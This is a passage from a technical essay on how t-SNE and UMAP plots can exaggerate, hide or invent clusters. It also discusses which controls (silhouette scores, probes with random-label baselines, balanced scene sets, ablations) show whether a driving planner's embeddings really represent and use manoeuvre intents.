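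Points that belong between two groups can also end up inside one of them. De Bodt and colleagues give the example of a child whose parents come from different continents. On a t-SNE plot of genomes, the child may appear within one parent's cluster, which makes the populations look more separate than they are.

The t-SNE settings affect how many clusters appear. *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis*, a 2019 tutorial, warns that the number can vary greatly with the perplexity. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) says that a small exaggeration factor gives more discrete clusters, while a larger one emphasises connections between them.

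### PCA and UMAP

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which the data vary most, and a PCA plot shows the first two. Because the plot is a projection, no two points can be further apart on it than in the data. A gap on the plot is therefore real, but overlapping points may be far apart in directions the plot omits. In de Bodt and colleagues' examples, the first two directions captured 49% of the variation among mouse brain cells, but only 6.6% among Wikipedia paragraphs and 5.8% among human genomes.

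UMAP, the method that *LAP* used to plot encoded trajectories, balances attraction and repulsion much as t-SNE does, but its stronger attraction makes clusters more compact. The 2019 tutorial recommended UMAP for exploring data, partly because it seemed to represent the underlying structure better. However, *UMAP does not preserve global structure any better than t-SNE* (Kobak and Linderman, 2019) reports that it has no such advantage when both methods start from the same initial positions. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) also warns researchers not to take findings from UMAP plots at face value.

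### Guarantees for well-separated clusters

Linderman and Steinerberger proved that clusters in the data appear in a t-SNE plot under certain conditions. If all members of a cluster have large enough neighbour probabilities for one another, early exaggeration with suitable settings shrinks the cluster exponentially fast into a small ball. Their proof does not rule out two clusters shrinking to the same place, though they consider this extremely unlikely with a random start.

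Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed this gap for clusters that are roughly spherical and well separated. Their definition uses a small number *γ* and a typical squared distance *b* for each cluster:

- No squared distance within the cluster is below *b*/(1 + *γ*), and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of *b*.
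- The squared distance between points in different clusters is at least 1 + *γ* log *n* times the larger of the two values of *b*.

If no cluster is too small, t-SNE very probably draws each one as a separate group of dots. Any two dots in a group are at most half as far apart as either is from any dot outside the group.

Clusters that appear as separate islands in a t-SNE plot can overlap in the data. For round Gaussian clouds in *d* dimensions, which have a radius of about √*d*, Arora and colleagues require the centres to be only about *d*^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In 10,000 dimensions, the radius would be about 100 and the required separation about 10. Arora and colleagues also show that when two clouds share the same centre but one is more spread out, t-SNE can still draw most of the tighter one as a cluster.

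### The same plot from strong and weak clusters

Readers of published plots need the converse guarantee, that islands on the plot mean well-separated clusters in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that there is no such guarantee. They measure separation with the silhouette score. For each point, let *a* be the average distance to the other points in its cluster and *b* the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

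$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A dataset's score is the average over all its points. A score near 1 means tight clusters with wide gaps between them, and 0 means that points are as close to another cluster as to their own.

The proof depends on what happens when every squared distance between two different scenes grows by the same constant *C*:

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\, e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2} \sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}$$

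Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between scenes *i* and *j*. The factor with *C* appears in every term, so it cancels. This holds for any width, so the perplexity rule gives the same widths as before. The probabilities *p* therefore stay the same, and so does the objective that t-SNE minimizes. Multiplying all distances by a constant also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the widths scale in proportion.

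Suppose all distances are 1 within clusters and 3 between them. The silhouette score is (3 - 1)/3, or 0.67. Now add 100 to every squared distance:

| | Original data | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within clusters | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 9 | 109 |
| Distance within clusters | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between clusters | 3 | 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
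| t-SNE plot | two islands | the same two islands |

With a width of 1, for example, a member of the other cluster gets e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, of the probability that a member of the same cluster gets. This holds in both columns because the squared distances differ by 8 in each.

The earlier guarantees also apply to the weakly clustered data. With a thousand scenes and *γ* = 0.01, both columns satisfy Arora and colleagues' definition. Linderman and Steinerberger state that, for clustered data and suitable settings, the plot has as many islands as the data has clusters. This is compatible with Bergam and colleagues' result because Linderman and Steinerberger define clusters by neighbour probabilities, which are identical in the two columns.

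Data like those in the second column can arise when each scene has its own noise direction. If each scene has the value √50 in an extra dimension where all other scenes have the value 0, the squared distance between any two scenes grows by 100, 50 from each scene. In a network's embeddings, such a direction might represent whatever is peculiar to one scene, such as the pattern of shadows on the road. Random noise in many dimensions has nearly the same effect, because random directions there are almost perpendicular. When Bergam and colleagues drew points from two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more equal as the dimension rose, but the plot looked much the same.

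Bergam and colleagues also built an "impostor" of a real dataset of 2,638 cells. Its clusters were much weaker, but its t-SNE plot was practically indistinguishable from the original's. The impostor kept the order of all distances, so each cell had the same nearest neighbours. The plot therefore showed neighbours correctly but didn't show how strongly the clusters differed. Many researchers run PCA before t-SNE, which makes the cancellation inexact. But in their tests on simulated data, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar plots after this step.

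Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that this property can be useful because it may filter out high-dimensional noise. The original difference between the clusters is still present in the second column, and t-SNE recovers it despite the private noise. This helps a researcher find out whether a shared difference exists, but it misleads anyone who takes a wide gap as evidence that the network represents two kinds of scene very differently.

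### Different plots from nearly identical data

Because of the same cancellation, almost identical datasets can give completely different plots. Dividing the squared distances of 1 and 9 by 1,000 and adding 1 gives 1.001 and 1.009, and the plot still shows the two original clusters. Suppose a second dataset sorts the same scenes into two different groups, with squared distances of 1.001 within each group and 1.009 between them. Its plot shows the new groups as clusters, even though no squared distance differs by more than 1% between the two datasets.

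Bergam and colleagues prove this for any two plots that t-SNE can produce and any tolerance, however small. They demonstrate it with 200 almost equidistant points. Such changes have to be carefully designed, and ordinary measurement noise would not produce a chosen plot. But distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, and t-SNE then bases the plot on small differences between them.

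### One added point

Adding a single point can also remove clusters from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed them as two clusters. When the researchers added one point at the mean, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot but remained in the PCA plot.

In high dimensions, the mean can be closer to every point than any two points are to each other. In the example with squared distances of 101 and 109, the mean is at a squared distance of about 52.5 from every scene, so adding it to the data makes it every scene's nearest neighbour. With 200 scenes per cluster and a perplexity of 30, t-SNE then assigns about 54% of each scene's probability to the mean, 33% to the scene's own cluster and 13% to the other cluster. Without the mean, practically all of the probability stays within the scene's own cluster.

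The two datasets have identical plots until someone adds a point at the mean. In the original data, with distances of 1 and 3, the mean lies at a squared distance of 2.5 from every scene. Each scene is closer to its own cluster than to the mean, so the new point should do little damage. For two equal clusters with uniform distances like these, the mean becomes every scene's nearest neighbour when the silhouette score falls below about 0.42. Bergam and colleagues' theorem uses such data. At a perplexity of 1, one added point makes it indistinguishable from data with no clusters.

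Added points can distort plots of real data too. In a set of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, adding 220 deliberately placed points halved the plot's silhouette score. A new point is unlikely to land where it does such damage by chance, so this is mainly evidence that data can have clusters that its plot doesn't show. A single added point affected UMAP less, though several could considerably change the shape of its clusters.

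### Outliers

An outlier is a point far from all the others, such as a very unusual traffic scene. t-SNE tends to draw it near a cluster because the method divides a total probability of 1 among each scene's neighbours, however distant they are. To match those probabilities, it has to place the outlier's dot near other dots. Bergam and colleagues prove that, in a large plot, the gap between one dot and all the others is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the plot, whatever the data. In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width.

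They give the example of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. The fraudulent records were outliers, and PCA kept most of them apart from the legitimate ones, but t-SNE mixed the two together. UMAP also hid outliers, often placing them deeper inside the clusters than t-SNE did. So a t-SNE or UMAP plot with no isolated dots is not evidence that a dataset contains no unusual scenes.

### Clusters that t-SNE misses

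t-SNE can also fail to show clusters without any designed interference. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, present five datasets, ranging from 58,000 space-shuttle records to 11 million simulated particle collisions. In each, they could sort the points into groups so that similar pairs fell mostly within the groups. The t-SNE plots showed no major clusters. Some looked like a diamond made of many small fragments, and the particle data looked like a hairball.

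They tried to repair the plots of the three smallest datasets, but changing the perplexity from 10 to 150 did not help, nor did changing the heaviness of the tail. Better search algorithms usually found arrangements with a lower divergence, but these did not show the clusters either. A different method, stochastic cluster embedding, did show them, although its plots had a higher divergence by t-SNE's measure. This is good evidence that the plots failed because of what t-SNE minimises, not because the search stopped too early.

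Yang and colleagues also checked whether real data meet the conditions of the two guarantees. Linderman and Steinerberger's condition failed for 23% of the pairs within clusters in one standard t-SNE benchmark and for 48% in another. It also failed on their own example, a set of handwritten digits. Arora and colleagues' separation condition failed on every dataset tested, whatever the value of *γ*. t-SNE can still work well when the conditions fail, because they are sufficient but not necessary. But the guarantees are little help in judging most real plots, including plots of embeddings from driving models unless someone has checked the conditions.

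### The dispute over single-cell plots

Biologists have argued most openly about whether these plots are worth making. In single-cell genomics, researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and plot each cell as a dot. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the plot with its 30 nearest in the full data. They used the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The average was consistently above 0.7, a distance at which the two lists share about 14 of their 30 cells.

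The plots also preserved larger structures poorly. When Chari and Pachter ranked cell types by their distance from one another, the rankings on the plot and in the full data had a correlation of at most 0.4. They also found groups of cells that were all equally close together and others that were all equally far apart, but both kinds of group looked equally scattered on a UMAP plot. Finally, they trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. By their two measures of how well a plot preserves distances, the elephant was about as good as t-SNE and UMAP, or better.

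Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced these scores in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* but objected to the choice of measures. They tested how often a dot's nearest neighbours belong to the same cell type. The rate was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP, and below 62% for PCA and the elephant. Because the cell types came from clustering, which might have biased the comparison, they repeated it on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

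The two papers' measurements of individual neighbours are compatible. Lause and colleagues found that t-SNE and UMAP kept between 15% and 40% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours. For lists of equal length, 40% corresponds to a Jaccard distance of 0.75. Most of a dot's neighbours on the plot are therefore not among its nearest neighbours in the data, but they tend to be cells of the same type. The papers' findings differ on whether the plots lose information about cell types. Chari and Pachter predicted types less accurately from the plots than from higher-dimensional representations, whereas Lause and colleagues found the plots at least as good as the full gene data. The teams used different datasets and numbers of neighbours, which may explain the difference.

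Lause and colleagues show convincingly that t-SNE plots are not arbitrary in the way the elephant is, but they do not show that the width of a gap is meaningful. In their results, the silhouette score was much higher on the plots than in the gene data. They suggest that distances between thousands of gene measurements are dominated by noise and may not be worth preserving. Bergam and colleagues would call the same increase exaggeration. Both descriptions can be right, and which one matters depends on whether the discarded variation is noise or something the researcher cares about.

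Both sides agree that the plots distort distances and are unsuitable for quantitative analysis. Chari and Pachter consider them counterproductive even for exploring data, while Lause and colleagues recommend them for forming hypotheses to test on the full data.

### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

De Bodt and colleagues give the most detailed current advice, a list of 20 recommendations. Their review grew out of a 2024 seminar, and its 21 contributors, who include Kobak and one of UMAP's inventors, favour using these plots carefully over abandoning them. Even they write that a two-dimensional plot should not support "definitive scientific statements about the data". They tell researchers to run clustering and classification on higher-dimensional data, and to independently test any pattern they see on the plot.

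Authors who rely heavily on a plot should report what share of nearest neighbours it preserves. They should also state the software version, the settings they used and any others they tried, and publish plots made with other methods. Without this information, readers of a single plot cannot tell whether the clusters appeared at every reasonable perplexity or only at the one published.

*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, published in March 2026, presents a software package that shows where t-SNE and UMAP plots distort the data. According to the paper, such plots are known to exaggerate differences between clusters, lose variation in density and show paths that do not exist in the data.

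A silhouette score computed from the original embeddings would be easy to add to any published plot. In the worked example, a score of 0.04 would have been a reason not to interpret the width of the gap. The two groups were still distinguishable despite the low score, because the private noise left the difference between them intact, and a classifier trained on the embeddings could have separated them.

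## Whether separate clusters show that a planner separates intents

Papers on driving models often print a plot with one island of dots per manoeuvre and conclude that the model distinguishes the manoeuvres and acts on the difference. This conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The plot shows groups.
2. The groups exist in the embeddings, not just on the plane.
3. The groups match intents.
4. The network formed the groups by learning to drive.
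5. The planner uses them to choose its path and speed.

Any of these can be false even when all the earlier ones are true. Several of the models below predict other road users' motion or compress recorded trajectories instead of planning, but the same questions apply to their plots.

### Clusters found on the plane

Demetriou et al. (2020), in *A Deep Learning Framework for Generation and Analysis of Driving Scenario Trajectories*, ran a clustering algorithm on t-SNE coordinates to sort the movements of vehicles near the ego vehicle into types. They used recordings from Volvo Cars, each listing a vehicle's position relative to the ego vehicle ten times a second. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it, turned each recording into a vector of fixed length. t-SNE then placed the vectors on a plane as dots, and the team clustered the dots with DBSCAN, which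 joins dots that have enough neighbours inside a chosen radius.

DBSCAN found five clusters with a radius of 9 and three with a radius of 9.6. The three clusters matched the team's labels exactly: passing on the left, passing on the right, and cutting in. But the team knew the labels when it tuned the radius. A wide range of settings gave five clusters, so someone without the labels would probably have reported five. Another random start of t-SNE could also have changed the gaps between the groups of points, and a radius of 9.6 might then have given a different result. The more convincing finding is that none of the five clusters mixed two labels.

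Demetriou and colleagues also looked for clusters without t-SNE. The three types overlapped on a plot of the first two principal components. DBSCAN on the first four components, which captured 75% of the variation, found four clusters and left some recordings unassigned. So the vectors probably contain groups, but the number of groups depends on the method.

Oversampling could also have sharpened the clusters. The team oversampled cut-ins because they were rarer than the other manoeuvres. If it did so by copying recordings, each copy would be at distance zero from its original, and t-SNE would place the two close together regardless of how cut-ins differ from other manoeuvres.

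Johnson and Dana (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Pattern Prediction*, clustered t-SNE coordinates with k-means, which divides data into however many groups the user chooses. They chose 20, and k-means would have returned 20 groups even if the points had been spread evenly over a disc. They write that each cluster corresponds to a unique action of the vehicle. But they also describe a gradual change across the plot, from sharp right turns through driving straight to sharp left turns, and a continuous range like this has no natural number of groups.

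To check whether groups exist in the embeddings, researchers can cluster the original vectors and report a silhouette score there. They should also repeat the plot with several random starts and perplexities, and count how often two scenes from the same island stay together. They can also colour the dots by recording. Johnson and Dana's data came from five videos totalling 1,694 seconds, and moments a second apart in one video are almost identical, so an island may contain one stretch of road instead of one manoeuvre.

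### Labels made from the same trajectories

The UMAP plot in *LAP* shows how labels can match an embedding almost by construction. In the LAP planner, an autoencoder first learns to compress trajectories into codes of ten numbers and rebuild them. A second network then learns to generate a suitable code for a traffic scene, and the autoencoder's decoder turns this code into a path.

The plot shows codes from the autoencoder, whose input was the recorded future trajectories, without the traffic scene. The dots therefore show how recorded drives differ, not how the planner represents a junction before choosing what to do.

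The ten intent categories came from running k-means on 100,000 trajectories. The team then encoded another 100,000 and coloured each dot by its category. The paper reports that each colour forms a compact region with little overlap, and concludes that the codes are "well aligned with high-level semantic modes of driving".

But both the colours and the codes come from the trajectories. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding each trajectory accurately, and the competing term, which pushes the codes towards a standard bell curve, has a weight of only one millionth. The codes must therefore retain most of the information about where the vehicle goes. Very similar codes decode into similar trajectories, and k-means usually gives similar trajectories the same label, so neighbouring dots will mostly share a colour, even in a fresh sample of trajectories.

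The plot would show compact regions of colour even if the data contained no manoeuvres. Suppose every vehicle drives straight ahead at a constant speed, the speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 20 metres per second, and the code records only speed. With ten groups, k-means would divide this range into bands about 2 metres per second wide, and the plot would show ten tidy regions even though every driver had the same intent. Gaps between the regions would be more informative, but UMAP can exaggerate gaps, and the paper gives no score for the original ten-number codes.

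The groups may also reflect speed more than direction. Two vehicles that drive straight for four seconds at 5 and 15 metres per second finish 40 metres apart. Two vehicles that make quarter-circle turns to the left and right at 5 metres per second finish only about 25 metres apart in the same time. If distances are measured in metres, k-means is therefore more likely to split the straight drives by speed than to separate the left turn from the right turn. The average trajectory of each group would show which groups represent manoeuvres and which represent speeds.

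*LAP* also gives evidence that its planner produces varied options. When the planner proposed three trajectories at a time, they were on average 2.03 metres apart, compared with 0.88 metres for Diffusion Planner, the model it builds on. In the pictured example, however, the proposals are right turns with different radii and speeds, so the added variety is in how the planner carries out one intent.

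A fairer plot would use labels that do not come from the trajectory, such as an annotator's judgement of what the driver was trying to do. It would also use the second network's internal vectors, which depend on the traffic scene. The Volvo labels have a similar weakness because the team assigned them by applying rules to the same positions the autoencoder compressed. A vehicle's sideways position alone distinguishes passing on the left from passing on the right.

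### Groups from separate branches

Clusters can also come from how engineers build a network. PrismAD has three branches with the same design but separate parameters. One handles road users, one handles road layout, and one handles intent in the form of a route command. Each branch receives its own kind of token along with a token for the ego vehicle. The t-SNE plot shows each branch's representation of the ego token, and Ding and colleagues treat the three clusters as qualitative evidence for using specialised branches.

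Untrained branches might well produce the same picture. Suppose each branch adds its own fixed vector of length 3 to a vector of length 1 that varies between scenes, and all these vectors are perpendicular. The squared distance between two scenes is then 1 + 1 = 2 within a branch and 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20 across branches. t-SNE would show three separate clusters even if the branches contained nothing useful about driving. Such fixed vectors could come from the branches' different random parameters or from the different kinds of token each branch receives.

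Whether the clusters are separate before training depends on how the branches start. They might overlap if all three branches began as copies of one planner and mostly passed the ego token through unchanged. Plotting the ego tokens before training would settle the question. Another control would give all three branches the same tokens but different random parameters. If the ego tokens still formed three clusters, the separation would not require the branches to handle road users, road layout and intent separately.

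### Groups that training enforces

An untrained network is a less useful control when training rewards the clusters directly. *INTENT* (Tang and Ma, 2025) presents a model that predicts the movements of pedestrians and vehicles. Before training, a rule labels the smoother trajectories as straight, left, right or static. One part of the training loss penalises the model for predicting the wrong label. Another part, a contrastive loss, pulls the representations of selected pairs of trajectories together and pushes those of other pairs apart.

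The model's t-SNE plots of pedestrian trajectories show groups that correspond to these classes, but the model was trained to separate them. The arrangement of the groups also partly reflects the designers' choices, since the paper gives straight and left as an example of classes to pull together, and static and straight as an example of classes to push apart.

As a good control, Tang and Ma trained a version of the model on plain coordinates without the intention components. Its representations were more uniform, and some classes were mixed together. Adding the intention components made the groups more distinct, though their boundaries remained vague. The groups were clearest when the model had the intention components and received speeds and directions instead of coordinates. The plots are therefore evidence that the intention training helped separate the clusters, but only weak evidence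 that a model would discover these intents without it.

The test pedestrians were not in the training data, so the plots also suggest that the grouping generalises. A table comparing predicted classes with rule-based ones would show this more precisely than the clusters do.

### Groups that repeat the input

Many planners receive a route command such as "left" or "straight". If their embeddings form one cluster per command, the simplest explanation is that the embeddings still contain the command, as they probably do in the planner of Gagvani and colleagues. The same explanation applies to speed, steering history and any other input that differs between manoeuvres.

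Two sets of scenes can separate the effect of the command from that of the manoeuvre. In the first, the command is always "straight", but the vehicle may drive on, yield or steer around a parked van. If the embeddings represent manoeuvres, these three cases should still be distinguishable. In the second, the command varies, but the road allows only one manoeuvre, such as following a bend. If the clusters persist in these scenes, they reflect the command.

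A simpler test is to change the command but not the scene. If the point moves to another cluster while the planned path stays the same, the clusters represent the command, not the planned manoeuvre. The planner WA-JEPA comes close to this case, since its internal state responded to a new command while its path hardly turned.

Plotting the raw inputs is another useful control. Johnson and Dana's plot can serve as one, because no network produced its vectors. Each vector contains ten consecutive readings of steering, braking and throttle, and t-SNE arranged the vectors by turning direction. If a planner received such readings as input, a similar arrangement of its embeddings would be weak evidence of what it had learned.

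A short list of simple quantities, such as ego speed, route command, road curvature and distance to the junction, is a better baseline for a camera-based planner than raw pixels, because two photographs of the same manoeuvre can differ at almost every pixel. An untrained copy of the planner is also a useful baseline, because layers with random parameters can preserve much of the information in their input. If the trained planner's embeddings separate intents no better than either of these baselines, the separation doesn't show that the planner learned to recognise intents.

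### Probes and scrambled labels

Probes avoid the distortions of a two-dimensional plot because they work on the full embedding. A probe's training and test sets should come from different drives. Otherwise, nearly identical frames from one approach to a junction can end up in both.

High accuracy on new scenes can still mislead if the probe has memorised places. Suppose most vehicles at one junction turn left and most at another go straight. A probe that recognises the junctions will predict the manoeuvre well without any information about intent.

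Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure this kind of memorisation in probes of language models. They gave each distinct word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising the words' labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

For a planner, researchers could give each junction a random "left" or "right" label and apply it to every scene recorded there. Suppose a probe predicts the true intent with 95% accuracy. If it also predicts the random labels with 90% accuracy, its selectivity is only 5 points, and memorised junctions could explain most of its success. If its accuracy on the random labels is only 55%, its selectivity is 40 points. Giving every scene its own random label would work less well, because no probe could predict those labels for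 new scenes, however much it had memorised. For the same reason, the control needs the same junctions in the training and test sets, but a final test of the probe should use junctions it has never seen.

*Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2021) shows how a classifier can strengthen the evidence from a plot. In the paper's simulation, the ego vehicle has to turn into a busy road at a T-junction. Conservative drivers yield if the ego vehicle moves in front of them, and aggressive ones don't. An autoencoder compressed each driver's recent trajectory into a code without receiving these labels. The code has only two numbers, so the team could plot it without t-SNE or UMAP.

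The plot shows two groups with some overlap. A linear classifier trained on the codes identified the driver type with 98.08% accuracy on test trajectories, compared with 60.22% for codes from an earlier method. Liu and colleagues found that the overlap contained very short trajectories and drivers whose following distance was between those of the two types. The classifier's accuracy is much better evidence than a plot alone because the labels came from the simulator's settings, the classifier was tested on new trajectories, and it used the codes directly, without a projection that could distort distances.

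The study lacks a raw-input baseline, which would have been easy to add. Each input trajectory includes the distance to the vehicle in front. The simulator gives conservative drivers a front gap of 0.5 to 0.7 metres and aggressive ones 0.3 to 0.5 metres, so a classifier that used only the average distance might have done well too.

### "Yield" and "go" that are really slow and fast

The hardest errors to detect arise when an intent almost always occurs together with something simpler. Suppose a planner's embeddings of junction scenes form two clear islands. The authors colour the dots by whether the ego vehicle yielded, find a close match and name the islands "yield" and "go". In fact, the embeddings differ only in ego speed. Vehicles that yield have usually started to slow down by the time of the recorded frame, so the 200 test scenes are distributed like this:

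| | Low speed | High speed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle yields | 95 | 5 |
| Vehicle goes | 5 | 95 |

Most of the usual controls would not reveal the mistake:

| Control | Result | Does it expose the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score on the original embeddings | High | No |
| Several random starts and perplexities | Two islands each time | No |
| Probe for yielding, tested on new scenes | 95% | No |
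| Same probe with random labels for junctions | About 50% | No |
| Classifier that receives only the ego speed | 95% | It raises suspicion |
| Equal numbers of all four kinds of scene | Probe falls to 50% | Yes |

The first four controls miss the error, which is in what the clusters are called, because the clusters are real and the probe identifies them correctly.

The speed-only classifier predicts yielding at least as well as the 512 numbers in an embedding do. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the embedding contains only speed. The embedding could represent both speed and yielding, which are almost impossible to tell apart in these scenes.

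The decisive control is a balanced set with 50 scenes in each cell of the first table. Slow vehicles that go include those moving off after a stop and those creeping through the junction in a queue. Fast vehicles that yield include those that have just come within sight of a crossing car and haven't braked yet. In the balanced set, the low-speed and high-speed clusters each contain 50 yielding scenes and 50 going scenes. The original probe classifies the slow yielding scenes and the fast going scenes correctly and all the others incorrectly, so its accuracy is 50%.

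A new probe, trained and tested on separate balanced sets, can then show whether the embedding contains information about yielding. If its accuracy also stays near 50%, there is no sign that the embedding represents yielding in a form this type of probe can read. If its accuracy reaches, say, 85%, the embedding contains that information, but the information isn't what formed the islands.

Balanced scenes require a definition of yielding that doesn't depend on speed. If a rule labels every vehicle below 2 metres per second as yielding, no slow vehicle can count as going, and one cell of the table stays empty. The "static" class in Tang and Ma's model similarly covers any trajectory with a low enough average speed, so a person standing still to let a car pass would get the same label as a person waiting for a friend. In simulation, a better rule is to run the scripted expert with and without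 the crossing car, and to count the scene as yielding only if the expert brakes because of that car.

The driver codes of Liu and colleagues may be a real example of this problem. Their conservative drivers aim for 2.4 metres per second and their aggressive ones for 3. The team recorded the training trajectories without the ego vehicle in the simulation, so no driver yielded to it, and the autoencoder could learn only about following distance, speed and similar habits. In this simulator, those habits reliably predict who will yield, because the same setting controls both. A real driver who follows closely might still let someone in. Adding fast drivers who yield and slow drivers who don't would show how much the codes depend on the simulator's link between these habits and yielding.

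### Intent without visible clusters

A t-SNE plot without separate clusters doesn't show that a planner ignores intent, partly because an intent may vary continuously. For example, a planner could represent how sharply it is about to turn as a position along one direction in its embedding, from a hard right at one end to a hard left at the other. Its t-SNE plot might then show a band or a single cloud, even though each scene's position along that direction specifies the turn. A probe that predicts the steering angle would be a better test of such a planner than one that predicts a class.

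Two distinct intents can overlap on a plot if scenes differ more in other ways. For example, suppose each embedding has 512 numbers. In one direction, left turns average -1 and right turns average 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. In the other 511 directions, values vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, regardless of the turn.

| | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| Two scenes with the same turn | 1,022 |
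| A left-turn and a right-turn scene | 1,026 |

Opposite turns add 4 to the squared distance between two scenes, but that squared distance has a standard deviation of about 64 across pairs. A scene's nearest neighbours are therefore almost as likely to involve the opposite turn as the same one, which leaves t-SNE with almost no information for separating the turns. The silhouette score is about 0.002. Yet along the direction that separates the turns, the boundary is five standard deviations from each average, so a linear probe with enough training scenes would make almost no mistakes.

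In the earlier example where two clusters stayed separate despite added noise, the noise increased every squared distance by the same amount. Here, the increase varies between pairs, and that variation hides the small difference due to the turn.

The absence of separate clusters is therefore weak evidence that a planner doesn't represent an intent. A failed probe is somewhat stronger evidence, but a linear probe can miss information that the network stores nonlinearly. A more flexible probe could find that information, but it could also memorise junctions more easily, so the control with random labels would be even more important.

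### From readable to used

A planner may not use an intent even if a probe can read it from the planner in balanced scenes at unfamiliar junctions, and can do so better than from the raw inputs or an untrained network. *GIN* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a driving system in which one module uses a vector about the surrounding traffic to predict the movements of other vehicles, and another module uses the same vector to control the ego vehicle. If a probe found other drivers' intents in such a vector, that information might be used only for the predictions.

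Ding and colleagues have a more direct test of use, though they present it as a comparison of designs. They took one trained version of PrismAD and left out some of its branches when combining the plans:

| Branches in use | Average distance from the recorded path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road users only | 0.552 m | 0.064% |
| Road users and road layout | 0.552 m | 0.054% |
| Road users and intent | 0.553 m | 0.052% |
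| All three | 0.550 m | 0.042% |

Leaving out the intent branch raises the average error by 2 millimetres and the collision rate from 0.042% to 0.054%. The branch's effect on accuracy is small, which readers could not tell from the clear gap between the intent group and the others on the t-SNE plot. The lower collision rate with the branch may be a real benefit, but the difference is about one case in 8,000.

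The intent branch could have larger effects than these averages show. Removing it could shift a plan by a metre yet leave the plan just as far from the recorded path, so the distance between the plans with and without the branch would better measure its influence. Many of the scenes also involve driving straight, where the route command matters little. Ding and colleagues evaluated the complete planner on 680 samples from turning scenes, and testing it on those samples without the intent branch would better show whether the branch helps the vehicle turn.

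In Tang and Ma's model, four small networks, one per intent class, each predict the next position, and the model averages their predictions, weighted by the predicted class probabilities. This lets the predicted intent directly affect the output, but it would have no effect if all four networks predicted the same position. Researchers could test whether intent matters by setting the probability of "left" to 1 and checking whether the predicted path bends left.

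Liu and colleagues went further than most and trained a driving policy that received their codes as input. At the junction, its success rate was on average 2 percentage points lower than that of a policy given the true driver types. Policies without driver information, or with codes from the earlier method, succeeded even less often. The codes therefore contain information that helps a policy drive. To find out how one trained policy uses them, the team could replace a conservative driver's code with an aggressive driver's code without moving any vehicle. If the ego vehicle then waited instead of pulling out, the code would have influenced its decision.

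Researchers can make the same replacement inside a planner by steering, which means moving an embedding along the direction a probe has found. For the junction planner, they would push the embedding towards "yield" while holding the ego speed fixed, and see whether the vehicle gives way.

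## Planners that look at the right object and follow the wrong rule

Even if the ego vehicle gives way when researchers push its embedding towards "yield", they don't know which feature of an ordinary junction scene makes it yield. Attention to an agent similarly doesn't show what rule the planner follows. A planner can attend to the right car, and change its plan because of that car, while following a rule that fails in another scene.

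### Two planners with the same attention map

Suppose two planners drive behind other cars. The gap planner brakes if, at the current speeds, the gap to the car ahead would shrink to less than 10 metres within two seconds. The presence planner brakes if any car is within 30 metres ahead. Both learned from recordings of city traffic in which every car within 30 metres was slow and close enough to brake for, and no car further away was. Both therefore reproduce the recorded driving perfectly. They also place the same attention on the car ahead in every scene.

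| Scene | Gap planner | Presence planner |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle at 10 m/s, car 15 m ahead at 5 m/s | Brakes | Brakes |
| Same scene with the car deleted | Keeps its speed | Keeps its speed |
| Ego vehicle at 10 m/s, car 15 m ahead pulling away at 14 m/s | Keeps its speed | Brakes |
| Ego vehicle at 20 m/s, stationary car 40 m ahead | Brakes | Keeps its speed |

In the first scene, deleting the car changes both plans in the same way, so the same map, which highlights the car, is faithful for both planners. The planners behave differently only in the last two scenes. The presence planner brakes needlessly for a car that is pulling away. It also starts braking only 30 metres from the stationary car, so it hits the car on a wet road, where the vehicle might need 40 metres to stop.

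To find such scenes, a tester has to keep the car in the scene and change something that the two rules treat differently, in this case the car's speed or distance. The tester therefore needs some idea of what the wrong rule might be.

### Causal confusion and the brake light

Imitation learning makes such wrong rules likely because it rewards a network for using any input that correlates with the demonstrated action. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) explain the problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* with an imaginary network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on and ignores the pedestrian who made the driver brake. A second network, with the dashboard masked out, has to rely on the pedestrian and drives well.

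The first network can score well on recorded data. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes five times for 20 frames each, and the light turns on and off one frame after the brake does. If the network copies the light, it is wrong only in the first frame of each braking period and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver in 990 frames. On the road it never brakes, because the light stays off until something else applies the brake.

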